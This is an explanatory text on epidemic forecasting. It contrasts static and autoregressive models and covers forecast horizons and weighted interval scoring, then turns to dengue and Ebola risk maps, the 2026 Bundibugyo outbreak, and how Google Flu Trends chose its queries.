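# Static and Dynamic Models for Epidemic Forecasting

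## Two kinds of prediction model and what each is asked to do

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many people a disease will infect, hospitalize or kill over a coming period, usually from counts that clinics, laboratories and hospitals report daily or weekly. Public health agencies use the estimates to plan staff, beds and vaccine supplies, and sometimes to decide whether to close schools or limit gatherings. The models come from statistics, machine learning and mathematical epidemiology. They differ a good deal in the information they use, and this largely determines which questions they can be used to answer.

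A health official in a region where influenza is rising has to answer three questions about hospital admissions. She needs to know how many to expect next week so that hospitals can set their rosters. She is considering a limit on large indoor gatherings and wants to know how it would change admissions. The region also closed its schools for two weeks last month, and the council wants to know how that affected admissions. She can check next week's forecast in ten days' time, but nobody can check the other two answers in that way, because the region cannot both have a restriction and not have it over the same period.

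### The static and the dynamic equation

Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Pandemic Management Architecture*, write down the two kinds of model side by side. Their paper surveys computing tools for COVID-19 and then sketches a system (a design, not a working product) in which phones and public databases feed data to servers. Four programs on those servers recommend how to share out vaccines, where to lock down and how people should move about, and predict where outbreaks will come. Two kinds of prediction model support the four programs. The static model is

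$$Y = f(X, D) + \epsilon$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, which may be infections, deaths or the load on hospitals. *X* is the set of factors, or measured conditions, such as population density, the age of the population or how much people travel. *D* is the set of decisions the authorities made, such as how many vaccine doses to send to a district or how long to keep a lockdown in place. The function *f* is the rule that turns factors and decisions into an outcome, and fitting the model means finding a good *f* from past records. It may be a simple weighted sum or a more flexible function such as a neural network. The error, ε, is the part of the outcome not explained by *X* and *D*.

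Suppose the fitted rule sets weekly admissions equal to 50, plus 4 times an index of how much people travel, minus 90 if schools are closed. With the index at 60, the model predicts 290 admissions if schools are open and 200 if they are closed. The rule does not use last week's admissions.

The dynamic model is

$$X_t = c + \phi_1 X_{t-1} + \phi_2 X_{t-2} + \dots + \phi_p X_{t-p} + \epsilon_t$$

*X*<sub>t</sub> is the value of a factor in period *t*, say this week, and *X*<sub>t−1</sub> is its value one period earlier. *p* is the number of past periods the model uses. Each φ is the weight on one past value, so φ<sub>1</sub> applies to last week's value and φ<sub>2</sub> to the value from the week before. *c* is a constant, and ε<sub>t</sub> is the error in period *t*. The model has no term for decisions, and statisticians call it autoregressive because it regresses a series on its own past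 values.

Roy and colleagues use the dynamic model to supply a "proxy" for current factor data that have not yet arrived, and the static model to relate past decisions to the outcomes that followed. The static model gives the vaccine program, for instance, some account of how its earlier allocations turned out. The two models also work in sequence. To get next week's admissions from the invented rule above, the official needs next week's travel index, which does not exist yet. A dynamic model can estimate the index from its recent values, and the static model can then use that estimate, including any error in it, to predict admissions.

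Their dynamic equation predicts factors, but it can also predict other quantities. If *X* is admissions, it predicts next week's admissions from those of the past few weeks. Most epidemic forecasters use it this way.

### Why an epidemic depends on its own past

For many quantities, yesterday's value helps to predict today's only because conditions change slowly. An epidemic has a stronger reason. People who caught the disease last week are the ones infecting others this week, so new infections are in a literal sense the product of earlier ones. Epidemiologists express this in the renewal equation:

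$$I_t = R_t \,(w_1 I_{t-1} + w_2 I_{t-2} + w_3 I_{t-3} + \dots)$$

*I*<sub>t</sub> is the number of new infections in period *t*. The weights *w* add up to 1, and each gives the probability that an infected person passes the disease on after a given number of periods. *R*<sub>t</sub> is the reproduction number, roughly how many others each infected person infects under the conditions of period *t*. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025) presents this equation as the most basic model of its type and calls the sum in brackets the transmission potential.

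For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there were 100, 80 and 60 infections in the last three weeks, most recent first, the sum in brackets is 50 + 24 + 12 = 86. If each infected person infects 1.2 others, the model predicts about 103 new infections in the coming week.

Multiplying the 1.2 through the brackets gives weights of 0.6, 0.36 and 0.24, which produces the dynamic equation of Roy and colleagues with *p* = 3 and *c* = 0. *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process* (2020) states explicitly that, for daily or weekly counts, the renewal equation is an autoregression whose weights follow from the timing of transmission. *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (2020) interprets it the same way. An epidemiologist using the renewal equation takes the weights from studies of who infected whom and when,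 and estimates *R*, whereas all the weights in an ordinary autoregressive model are estimated from the data. The derivation paper acknowledges that ordinary autoregressive models forecast very well, but calls them largely a "black box" with respect to the underlying disease.

The static equation has no term for the number of people who are infectious now, so a purely static model gives the same prediction for two towns with the same weather, travel and school closures, even if one has ten cases and the other a thousand. The dynamic equation accounts for current infections but is slow to reflect a new restriction, because its weights contain *R*, which the restriction lowers. If a new limit on gatherings cut *R* from 1.2 to 0.9, there would be about 77 infections in the example above, but an autoregressive model fitted to the earlier weeks would keep predicting 103 until it had enough new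 data to change its weights.

Admissions trail infections by days or weeks, and only a small share of infected people need a hospital, so the weights in a model of admissions don't have the same clear biological meaning. Admissions still depend on past admissions, strongly enough to raise the standard for any proposed predictor. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between indicators that line up with later admissions in retrospect, those that improve forecasts for weeks outside the fitted data, and those that still help after reporting delays have used up part of their lead. An indicator that runs two weeks ahead of admissions but takes a week to reach the analyst gives only one week's warning. The paper recommends testing indicators inside a predictive model and comparing the result with a baseline.

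### Fitting an autoregressive model by regression

Textbooks and surveys often set "supervised learning" against "time-series models". A supervised method learns from examples for which the right answer is known: here are the inputs, here is the outcome, find the rule. Autoregressive models look like something else, but a short series is enough to show that they are not. Suppose a hospital region reports 100, 120, 150, 180 and 220 flu admissions in five successive weeks. To fit a model with one past value (*p* = 1), write each week next to the one after it:

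| Input: admissions in one week | Answer: admissions in the next week | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 122 |
| 120 | 150 | 146 |
| 150 | 180 | 183 |
| 180 | 220 | 219 |

This table has four supervised examples. Ordinary least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors, fits them with a constant of 0.07 and a weight of 1.22. With 220 as the latest input, the forecast for week 6 is 268.

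Asking whether a model is supervised or autoregressive mixes up two independent questions. One is what method is used to fit the model, such as least squares, a decision tree, a neural network, or the specialized estimation routines of classical time-series statistics. The other is whether the inputs include past values of the series. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, a survey by Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022), classifies autoregressive models as one branch of regression. Roy and colleagues come closer to the usual division, listing linear regression, decision trees and support vector machines under static models, and autoregressive models and a type of recurrent neural network under dynamic ones. These lists are fair examples of common practice, but an analyst can also give a decision tree last week's admissions.

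A *lag regression* is a supervised regressor whose inputs include past values of the series. With the table above, building one takes only a change of method, for example from least squares to gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table can also have columns for factors or decisions. According to the survey by Rodríguez and colleagues, one team early in the COVID-19 pandemic used a linear model whose inputs were official counts from the previous three weeks, the number of media reports, and the number of searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Under the definitions used by Roy and colleagues, that model is neither purely static nor purely dynamic.

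A more elaborate case is the flu model in *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which forecasts hospital admissions in US states. Its main component is gradient boosting on 114 inputs. Sixty-five of these only identify the location, and a few give its population, the week of the season and the distance from Christmas. Thirty-nine describe the recent course of the series: the last reported value, averages over two and four weeks, the slope and curvature of curves fitted to the last three to six weeks, and the same quantities one and two weeks earlier. None of the inputs covers weather, travel or decisions by authorities. The component uses a supervised regression method, but its inputs make it a dynamic model.

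The trees predict the change in rescaled admissions since the last report, and the program then adds that change to the last reported value. This makes it easier to use one model for large and small states, and a prediction of zero means no change.

### Forecasting more than one week ahead

A forecast's *horizon* is the time between the last available data and the week being predicted. Hospitals usually plan for more than one week, so a model with a one-week horizon has to be extended somehow to predict three weeks ahead.

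In an iterated (or recursive) forecast, the analyst uses each prediction as the input for the next. The five-week model predicted 268 for week 6. With 268 as the input, it predicts 326 for week 7, and with 326 as the input, it predicts 397 for week 8. In a direct forecast, the analyst fits a separate model for each horizon. For two weeks ahead, the analyst fits a line to three pairs of counts taken two weeks apart (100 and 150, 120 and 180, 150 and 220), and the line predicts 318 for week 7. For three weeks ahead, only two pairs are left. A line passes exactly through any two points, so the perfect fit is almost no evidence that the resulting prediction of 420 for week 8 is accurate.

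| | Week 6 | Week 7 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated forecast | 268 | 326 | 397 |
| Direct forecast | 268 | 318 | 420 |
| Last reported value | 220 | 220 | 220 |

Green, Day and colleagues (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that there are exceptions to the old rule of thumb that iterated forecasts are more biased, because the errors of one slightly wrong model compound, and direct forecasts are more variable, because each model has less to learn from. For a linear model with two past values, they prove that any two-week direct rule has an equivalent one-week rule applied twice, so neither approach is inherently more biased. With nonlinear models, the result depends on the data. In their test on a standard benchmark series, a very small neural network had lower errors two steps ahead when iterated, but its errors varied more between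 training runs, the reverse of the rule of thumb.

Green and colleagues also find that iterated forecasts tend to do better when the process itself is erratic, and direct forecasts when the measurements are poor, presumably because an iterated model learns its one-step rule from distorted neighboring values. Epidemic counts have both problems. Counts for the latest weeks are often incomplete and change later, which seems to favor direct forecasts, though the study did not test epidemic data.

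Mixed designs are common. *Forecasting* (2020) describes hybrids in which one model produces iterated forecasts and another learns to correct their errors at each horizon. Ray and colleagues use both approaches within a single system. Their gradient boosting takes the horizon as one of its 114 inputs, so one set of trees predicts every horizon directly. A separate autoregressive component with eight past values runs forward one week at a time. It also uses a marker for closeness to Christmas, and it needs future values of that marker, which it forecast from past ones. Ray and colleagues call this "likely not ideal", since the date of Christmas is known in advance. Travel, weather and search volume have to be predicted, so every iterated forecast that relies on their future values requires a second forecast.

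### The persistence baseline and the weighted interval score

The bottom row of the table above is the simplest forecast, which assumes that whatever hospitals last reported will continue. This *persistence baseline* is competitive over one or two weeks, especially when an epidemic is flat or about to change direction.

Forecasters add uncertainty to the last-value forecast so that they can compare it fairly with models that state theirs. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a 2026 study of West Nile virus forecasts, describes the version that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses in FluSight, its flu forecasting challenge, and that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub also used. The central forecast is the last observed value. The spread comes from past week-to-week changes, each counted once as a rise and once as a fall of the same size. In the five-week series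 the changes were 20, 30, 30 and 40, so the possible values for next week run from 180 to 260 around a center of 220. Because every rise has a matching fall, the center stays at 220 even though admissions have gone up every week.

Scoring such forecasts takes more than the distance between one number and the truth. A forecaster who says "between 250 and 290" has committed to more than one who says "between 50 and 600", and deserves a better score if right and a worse one if wrong. The *weighted interval score* (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for COVID-19 forecasts, does this in two steps. Each prediction interval first gets an interval score:

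$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

The interval runs from *l* to *u*, and *y* is what happened. The share of outcomes that the forecaster expects to fall outside the interval is α, so an 80% interval has α = 0.2. The symbol **1** switches a penalty on only when its condition is true. The score is thus the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the truth lies below it or above it. The penalty grows with the size of the miss, and it is steeper for intervals that claim more certainty of containing the truth. WIS then combines the *K* intervals with the distance from the central forecast, the median *m*:

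$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Big(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\Big)$$

Suppose the autoregressive model forecasts 268 admissions with an 80% interval from 225 to 315, the baseline forecasts 220 with an 80% interval from 180 to 260, and the week brings 276. The model's interval is 90 wide and contains the truth, so its interval score is 90. Its WIS is (½ × 8 + 0.1 × 90) / 1.5 = 13 / 1.5, or about 8.7. The baseline's interval is 80 wide and misses by 16, which costs 10 × 16 = 160, for an interval score of 240. Its WIS is (½ × 56 + 0.1 × 240) / 1.5 = 52 / 1.5, about 34.7. Lower is better. Dividing the first by the second gives the model a relative WIS of 0.25, and any value below 1 means that it beat the baseline. (One week settles nothing, of course; evaluations average over many weeks and places.)

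The hubs ask for more detail than this, a median and eleven intervals from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasts from wastewater data, calls WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Part of its appeal is that it is in the units of the data and reduces to the absolute error when a forecaster gives a single number. It also gives credit to forecasts that are nearly right. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centered near 60 and the other near 80 and somewhat narrower, when the count turned out to be 190. The older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact result, is better for the forecast centered near 60 because its tail is a little fatter. WIS, where lower is better, is 87.8 for the forecast centered near 80 and 103.9 for the other. If the count were hospital beds, the WIS ranking seems right, because a planner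 preparing for the pessimistic end of the forecast centered near 80 would have had 128 beds ready instead of 118.

When scores are in natural units, places with large counts dominate the average. Ray and colleagues therefore left national forecasts out of their evaluation. Teams also skip some weeks or places, so hubs compute relative WIS by comparing each pair of teams on the forecasts both made, then averaging the score ratios and rescaling them so that the baseline scores 1. Because the score depends on the baseline, a 0.9 in *EpiFlow*, which uses an autoregressive model as its reference, is not equivalent to a 0.9 against persistence. *Mind the Baseline* compared ten candidate baselines on data from the COVID-19 and flu hubs and found that the choice greatly affected how forecasts fared.

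### Umbrellas and rain dances

If a model has a low WIS, the official can trust its number for next week, but the score may not help her decide on the limit on gatherings. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference between these two uses of a model with toy examples. One policymaker sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile if rain is likely and has no effect on the rain. Another faces a drought and has to decide whether to invest in a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if it causes rain.

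They put this in one line of calculus. Let *D* be the decision, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from a little more of the decision is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dD} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial D} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial D}$$

The first term on the right is the direct payoff of the decision, which depends on the level of *Y*, so calculating it requires a prediction. The second term includes ∂*Y*/∂*D*, the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating that requires causal evidence. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a prediction, because the umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, while deciding whether to do a rain dance requires only causal evidence, because the dance has no direct payoff.

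Rostering extra nurses doesn't change how many people catch flu, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. The official therefore needs the most accurate forecast she can get and need not care why it works. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this gives the modeler a lot of freedom. In one of their examples, an ordinary regression estimates one weight as 1, give or take 0.001, and another as 4, give or take 10. Shrinking the second weight towards zero biases it but may improve predictions by removing noise. Machine-learning methods do this systematically, so their weights are no longer a reliable guide to what a change in an input would do.

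A limit on gatherings is mainly meant to reduce infections, so deciding whether to impose one requires an estimate of its effect. It also requires a forecast, because a restriction that prevents a fifth of admissions would prevent 100 in a week that would otherwise bring 500, but only 10 in a week that would bring 50. Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish predictions, which describe the most likely course of the epidemic, from projections, which describe its course under a stated scenario, such as a mask mandate that a given share of people follow. To make a projection, the modeler has to assume how much the measure lowers transmission.

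An accurate forecast does not by itself show what an intervention would do. *From algorithms to action*, a 2024 paper on medical decisions, points out that a model of patients' outcomes implicitly assumes that doctors will go on choosing treatments as they always have. Epidemic forecasts likewise depend on the authorities responding to rising admissions much as they did in the years that supplied the data. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) adds that an input can predict an outcome well because it is a consequence of that outcome. For example, hospitals' orders for antiviral drugs might forecast reported admissions well, but cutting the orders would not keep anyone out of hospital.

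The council also wants to know how last month's school closure affected admissions, which is the difference between the admissions that occurred and those that would have occurred with the schools open. Either kind of model can estimate the second number. With a static model, the analyst sets the closure in *D* to zero and computes the predicted admissions. Roy and colleagues use static models this way, but authorities tend to close schools when admissions are already climbing, which can bias the estimated effect. With a dynamic model, the analyst fits the weeks before the closure and forecasts the weeks after it. If the five-week series had ended with a closure, the forecast for week 6 would be 268, and a count of 210 would suggest that the closure prevented 58 admissions. That estimate holds only if nothing else changed that week, but during a flu season people are also gaining immunity,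 the weather is shifting, and some families start keeping their children at home before being told to.

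## Risk maps: predicting where dengue and Ebola can occur

A health ministry deciding which districts should get Ebola test kits needs to know where the disease could appear. Most of its districts have never recorded a case, so they have no case series to forecast. Epidemiologists have used static models to answer this question for dengue, a viral fever that *Aedes* mosquitoes spread, and for Ebola, which people first catch from infected wild animals and then pass to one another.

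The method comes from ecology, where biologists estimate the range of a species from sightings. It is supervised classification in which each example is a place, the inputs are factors such as climate, vegetation, animal hosts and population, and the label is whether anyone has recorded the disease there. In the static equation, *Y* becomes a yes or no and there are no decisions *D*.

### Occurrence records and artificial absences

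The 2013 global dengue map started from 8,309 confirmed occurrences between 1960 and 2012. *A global compendium of human dengue virus occurrence* (Messina, Brady and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team collected them from journal articles, case reports and informal online sources. An occurrence means at least one infection in a 5 by 5 km cell within a calendar year, so a cell with a thousand cases that year counts the same as a cell with one.

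*Mapping the zoonotic niche of Ebola virus disease in Africa* (Pigott, Golding and colleagues, 2014) uses only 81 records to map where Ebola enters the human population. Thirty mark places where the virus apparently passed from an animal to a person, and 51 mark infections in animals, mostly gorillas, chimpanzees and bats. The records exclude everyone who caught Ebola from another person, and so nearly all of the 2,322 human cases known before December 2013, because those cases show how the disease spreads among people.

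A classifier also needs locations without the disease, but these are rarely recorded. Pigott and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 random locations across Africa, with more in populous areas, where people would be more likely to report a case. The dengue team chose its absence points based on the strength of evidence that a country had no dengue. It kept them within a set distance of known occurrences, because distant points, such as ones in Siberia, would mostly reflect that dengue is tropical. Some absence points were bound to fall where dengue circulates unnoticed, so the team added artificial presence points to compensate. No single distance or number of points was clearly right, so the team fitted 336 models with different values and averaged them.

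### Boosted regression trees

Both teams fitted boosted regression trees, a form of the gradient boosting that Ray and colleagues use for flu. Each small tree sorts cells by a few yes-or-no questions about their factors and adds an amount to a running score. With *M* trees, the prediction for a cell with factors *x* is

$$F(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} T_m(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}}$$

where *T*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) is the amount that tree *m* adds, and the second formula turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A real model has hundreds or thousands of trees. An invented one with three could treat a forest cell like this:

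| Tree | Question | Answer for this cell | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the vegetation dense? | Yes | +0.6 |
| 2 | Is the land above 1,200 m? | Yes | −0.2 |
| 3 | Are the nights warm and the vegetation dense? | Yes | +0.7 |

The total is 1.1, which gives *p* = 0.75. Pigott and colleagues reduced the weight of the background locations until together they counted as much as the disease records. A value of 0.75 therefore means that conditions like this cell's are about three times as common among the records as in the background, not that the cell has a 75% chance of Ebola. The output ranks cells, and the chance of an outbreak in any one of them is tiny.

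The Ebola map shows the average of 500 model fits to resampled data for each 5 km cell. Vegetation density accounted for 65% of the splits in the model's decision trees, elevation for 12%, and the estimated range of three suspected host bats for only 4%.

"Mapping the zoonotic niche of Ebola virus disease in Africa" counts a map cell as at risk if its predicted suitability for Ebola is at least 0.673, the lowest value at any precisely located human infection from an animal. The at-risk cells hold 22.2 million people and fall in 22 countries, 15 of which had never reported an outbreak that began there. A country is listed if it contains even one such cell. The precisely located past infections all fall inside the at-risk area because the cut-off was chosen to include them, so their location there is not evidence that the map works.

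The dengue team also estimated numbers of infections. It used 54 studies that had followed groups of people over time to relate a cell's risk value to the share of residents infected in a year, then applied that relation to the world's population. It estimated that there were 390 million infections in 2010, with a 95% interval from 284 to 528 million, and that 96 million of them were severe enough to disrupt a person's routine. The total was more than three times the figure that the World Health Organization (WHO) was using. The team estimated that Africa had about as many of these more severe infections as the Americas, though Africa had the poorest records of any continent. Such estimates are a large part of the appeal of risk maps, but they are also the hardest part to check.

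### Why the maps do not need case counts

Neither model uses a cell's own case counts as an input. Leaving them out makes forecasts of next week's admissions unreliable, but it has little effect on predictions of whether an outbreak could occur in a place.

The factors also change slowly, and satellites measure most of them everywhere, including districts without a clinic. Pigott and colleagues averaged vegetation and temperature over 2000 to 2012 to remove seasonal and yearly swings. If this month's images or case reports were missing, the map would barely change. The gap would affect a dynamic model more, because the latest values are its main input.

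The approach assumes that a disease's environmental limits stay much the same over the decades the records cover. Lim, Shearer and colleagues (2025), in *The overlapping global distribution of dengue, chikungunya, Zika and yellow fever*, call this "niche conservatism" and rely on it to pool records from 1927 to March 2024.

A static model can use recent data. In *Predictive Model for Estimating Annual Ebolavirus Spillover Potential*, Telford, Amman and colleagues (2025) fitted boosted trees to places where Ebola passed from animals to people. Their predictors included yearly population and forest loss in the same year and the two years before. The estimates change from year to year, but the model does not use past case counts as predictors. Forest and population data usually become available several months after a year ends.

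### Tests on places and years left out of training

The usual score for these maps is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen disease record a higher value than a randomly chosen background point. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The dengue map scored 0.81 and the Ebola map 0.85. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing which points the model had to tell apart, because a model can easily separate rainforest from desert.

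Test scores also depend on which records the modelers held back. Disease records cluster, so a randomly chosen test record often has a training record close by, and the score comes out too high. Pigott and colleagues countered this by matching test points for distance, and by training on a tenth of the data at a time and testing on the other nine tenths. Paasi, Malaika and colleagues (2026), in *High‐Resolution Mapping of Environmental Suitability for Reported Ebola Spillover Events in Uganda*, divided the country into four bands from north to south, trained on three and tested on the fourth. The AUC was 0.93 on the training data and 0.85 on the bands left out, which gives an idea of how large the inflation can be.

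The West African epidemic was a more informative test because it began, in December 2013, in Guinea, outside the range that earlier maps had predicted. When Pigott and colleagues refitted their model without the Guinea record, it still rated the region as highly suitable, and the presumed first village was within 5 km of a cell marked as suitable. This is good evidence that the model can identify suitable places missing from its training data, although those data still included a human infection in Côte d'Ivoire and infected bats in Ghana.

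The 2014 Ebola map did less well on later records. *Updates to the zoonotic niche map of Ebola virus disease in Africa* (Pigott, Millear and colleagues, 2016) checked six new records against it. Two lay inside the marked area and one, a human outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was less than 10 km from it. The other three, all animal infections, were outside, to the north and south. The updated map covers 23 countries and has an AUC of 0.82. Its country totals add up to about 30 million people at risk, up from 22 million, but the update also used a different cut-off, so the rise is weak evidence of any change in Ebola itself.

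Telford and colleagues tested their model on whole years held out of training, which is closer to how a ministry would use a map. The AUC was 0.88 for all species of the virus together and 0.92 for the Zaire species alone. They then checked the two animal-to-human infections of 2022, which were also held out. The one at Mbandaka, in Congo, occurred in a health zone containing the square kilometer with the highest predicted risk in equatorial Africa for 2021. The other, in Uganda's Mubende district, was only in the top 12% for overall risk, but in the top 0.3% for the increase in risk since the year before.

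Telford concedes that two outbreaks are a small sample. The comparison also favors the predictions by taking the best cell in each area and counting a hit on either risk or increase. The increase in Mubende depends partly on forest loss in 2022, which nobody could have known until after that year. A ministry might therefore have had the Mbandaka ranking in time, but not the Mubende one.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

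The Congolese health ministry declared an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola on 15 May 2026. According to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, the first alert had come ten days earlier from Mongbwalu, in the northeastern province of Ituri. WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November, and Euronews' *Ebola cases in Congo surpass 12,000 in fastest-growing outbreak* (2026) reported more than 12,000 cases nine days later.

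The outbreak seems to have begun in an area suitable for Ebola. KRISP's *Ebola Spillover Risk* (2026), a notice from a South African research institute about a new preprint, describes Ituri as a place that combines ecological suitability with mining, conflict and food insecurity. But the suitability map in that preprint dates from 2026, so it supports the 2014 map less strongly than the Guinea test does. The 2014 map gave Congo the largest population at risk, but Congo is so big that a match at the country level is weak evidence for the map.

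Checking a risk map at the level of a single cell would require knowing where the virus passed from an animal to a person. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* identifies the probable first case as a volunteer health worker who fell ill in the city of Bunia on 24 April. But Global News' *2,000 people in Congo dead amid rapidly expanding Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that sequencing dates the start of the outbreak to February, so the first infection may have happened somewhere else.

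The preprint's main contribution is to add mining, bushmeat activity, settlement, forest loss and conflict to the ecological factors. The South African National Bioinformatics Institute (SANBI) reports that this raised the model's score on past infection sites from 0.78 to 0.97, and KRISP identifies mining as the most consistent contributor over the past decade. The gain is big, but those sites were already known, so the next few outbreaks will be a fairer test.

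### Uneven surveillance, new climates and missing dates

A case is recorded only if a sick person reaches a clinic, is tested and is reported, so a map fitted to case records partly reflects where health care is available. Paasi and colleagues allowed for this in Uganda by drawing more background points near health facilities, which they say reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also trained their model on 71 localities, although they list only seven outbreaks since 2000, two of them imported. Many of the localities therefore probably mark spread between people, which may be why the map rates the outskirts of Kampala as highly as the forest edge.

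Lim and colleagues tackle reporting more directly. They first fitted a model to 21,700 locations with reports of many viral diseases, using national income, travel time to clinics and similar factors, to estimate how likely each place is to report an infection. That estimate then enters the disease model as a fixed term:

$$\text{logit}(P_i) = f(X_i) + \log\big(S_i\,(1-V_i)\big)$$

*P*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that location *i* is a disease record rather than a background point, and the logit is the logarithm of its odds. *S*<sub>i</sub> is the reporting estimate, and *V*<sub>i</sub> is vaccination coverage, which the dengue model sets to zero. The fixed term is about −0.1 when *S*<sub>i</sub> is 0.9 and −2.3 when it is 0.1. The model therefore predicts few records where reporting is poor, without *f* having to represent the climate there as unsuitable.

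Their map shows less risk at the edges of dengue's range, including parts of the United States and western Europe, than the map in *The current and future global distribution and population at risk of dengue* (Messina, Brady and colleagues, 2019). It also adds areas in Mexico, Europe and the Middle East. By its estimate, 5.66 billion people still live in places suitable for dengue, chikungunya or Zika. The correction for reporting is imperfect because the diseases used to estimate reporting are themselves more common in some places than others. Overall AUC was above 0.97, but it was nearer 0.8 in some regions, and for dengue it was lowest in South America.

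Tree-based models extrapolate poorly to a warmer climate because a tree can only split within the range of its training data. Above the hottest training temperature, its prediction no longer changes with temperature. If the hottest training cell averages 30°C, the model gives a future cell at 33°C the same temperature effect, whether the extra heat helps the mosquitoes or kills them. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that dengue's range will shift only gradually, but they add that an event such as the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* invading mainland Europe could change the risk quickly.

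Even a perfect risk map would not predict when an outbreak will happen or how large it will be. Guinea's environment closely resembled that of earlier outbreaks, most of which died out after a few rounds of infection, but the epidemic that started there killed more than 11,000 people. This difference in size came largely from how the disease spread among people, which the map leaves out. To project the size of the 2026 outbreak, the CDC used a model of person-to-person transmission, described in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. Weekly and seasonal dengue forecasts also need information about changes over time, which a risk map averages out.

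### Surveillance sites, test kits and vaccine stocks

A health ministry can choose the districts where it trains doctors using predicted risk alone, because the training does not change where the Ebola virus crosses from animals. In *Can deforestation predict Ebola outbreaks* (Mukpo 2026), Telford says that predicting exactly when and where an outbreak will happen is "impossible", and that the value lies in warning physicians and catching cases early. Protecting forest would prevent Ebola only if forest loss contributes to infections. Forest loss predicts infections well, but Telford cautions that it may be a proxy for something unmeasured.

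A ministry's budget limits how much of a risk map it can act on. Telford and colleagues doubt that actively searching for cases everywhere with above-average risk would be a good investment, and suggest training health workers in the highest-ranked places. In Uganda, the top tier covers 5.8% of the land but has about 12.6 million residents, 29% of the population, so focusing on it excludes fewer people than its small area suggests. Lim and colleagues recommend targeted testing in places that are suitable for dengue but have no recent records of it, to find out whether the disease is absent or undetected.

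The approved Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, works against the Zaire species and does not target Bundibugyo. The 2014 map pools the species, so it could help planners decide where to put a cold store but not which vaccine to keep in it. Paasi and colleagues fitted a separate Bundibugyo map for Uganda, but they treat it as exploratory because it is based on only seven records. Test kits are easier to choose, because a broad test can detect a species that a Zaire-specific test misses. In Bunia in May 2026, the first test was specific to the Zaire species and came back negative, and a laboratory in Kinshasa found the virus with a broader one. A pooled map is a reasonable guide to where to stock the broader test.

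## Google Flu Trends: estimating this week's flu from searches

Google Flu Trends was also a static model. Google ran it from 2008 to 2015 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States in the current week, an estimate forecasters call a nowcast. Its input was what people typed into a search engine, which can change within days, whereas the inputs of a risk map, such as climate and vegetation, change slowly, and their link to disease changes more slowly still. The original model did not use official figures for earlier weeks as inputs, although they were available throughout.

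### Late official figures and next-day search data

The CDC tracks flu through influenza-like illness, defined as a fever with a cough or sore throat. Nearly 3,000 health-care providers report how many of their patients have it, and the CDC publishes these cases as a percentage of all patient visits. Other viruses cause the same symptoms, so the percentage is only a proxy for flu. The CDC publishes the figure for each Sunday-to-Saturday week on the following Friday (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*). On a Wednesday, the latest available figure therefore covers a week that ended eleven days earlier.

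Someone with a fever may search for remedies the same evening. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) reported that their search-based estimates lagged by about one day, compared with one to two weeks for the CDC's reports. The team, from Google and the CDC, proposed the method as a supplement to ordinary surveillance.

### Forty-five queries out of 50 million

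Their model has one input and two fitted numbers:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \epsilon$$

*P* is the share of doctor visits in a region and week that are for flu-like illness. *Q* is the share of Google searches in the same region and week that are about flu. The logit keeps the estimated share between 0 and 1. With invented values of 1.4 for β<sub>0</sub> and 1 for β<sub>1</sub>, the model estimates that 2.0% of visits are for flu-like illness when 0.5% of searches are about flu, and 3.9% when 1% are. The estimate does not depend on last week's flu. This is the static equation with a single factor and no decisions.

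Ginsberg and colleagues used an automated method to choose the flu-related searches. They took the 50 million most common queries in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of searches in each of nine regions. They then fitted the formula with one query at a time as *Q*, using 96 weeks of data, and measured how well its estimates correlated with the CDC's figures in another 32 weeks. They did this four times in each region, holding out a different 32 weeks each time, which gave 36 correlations per query. They ranked the queries by the average of these correlations (after a standard transformation). In total, they fitted 450 million models.

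Next they added up the top-ranked queries, including one more each time, and found that the top 45 gave the best estimates for weeks outside the fitted data. All 45 had some connection to flu, such as its complications or remedies, but 19 of the next 55 had none. Searches about high school basketball, for example, ranked highly because its season falls in the flu season. Accuracy dropped sharply after they added query 81, "oscar nominations".

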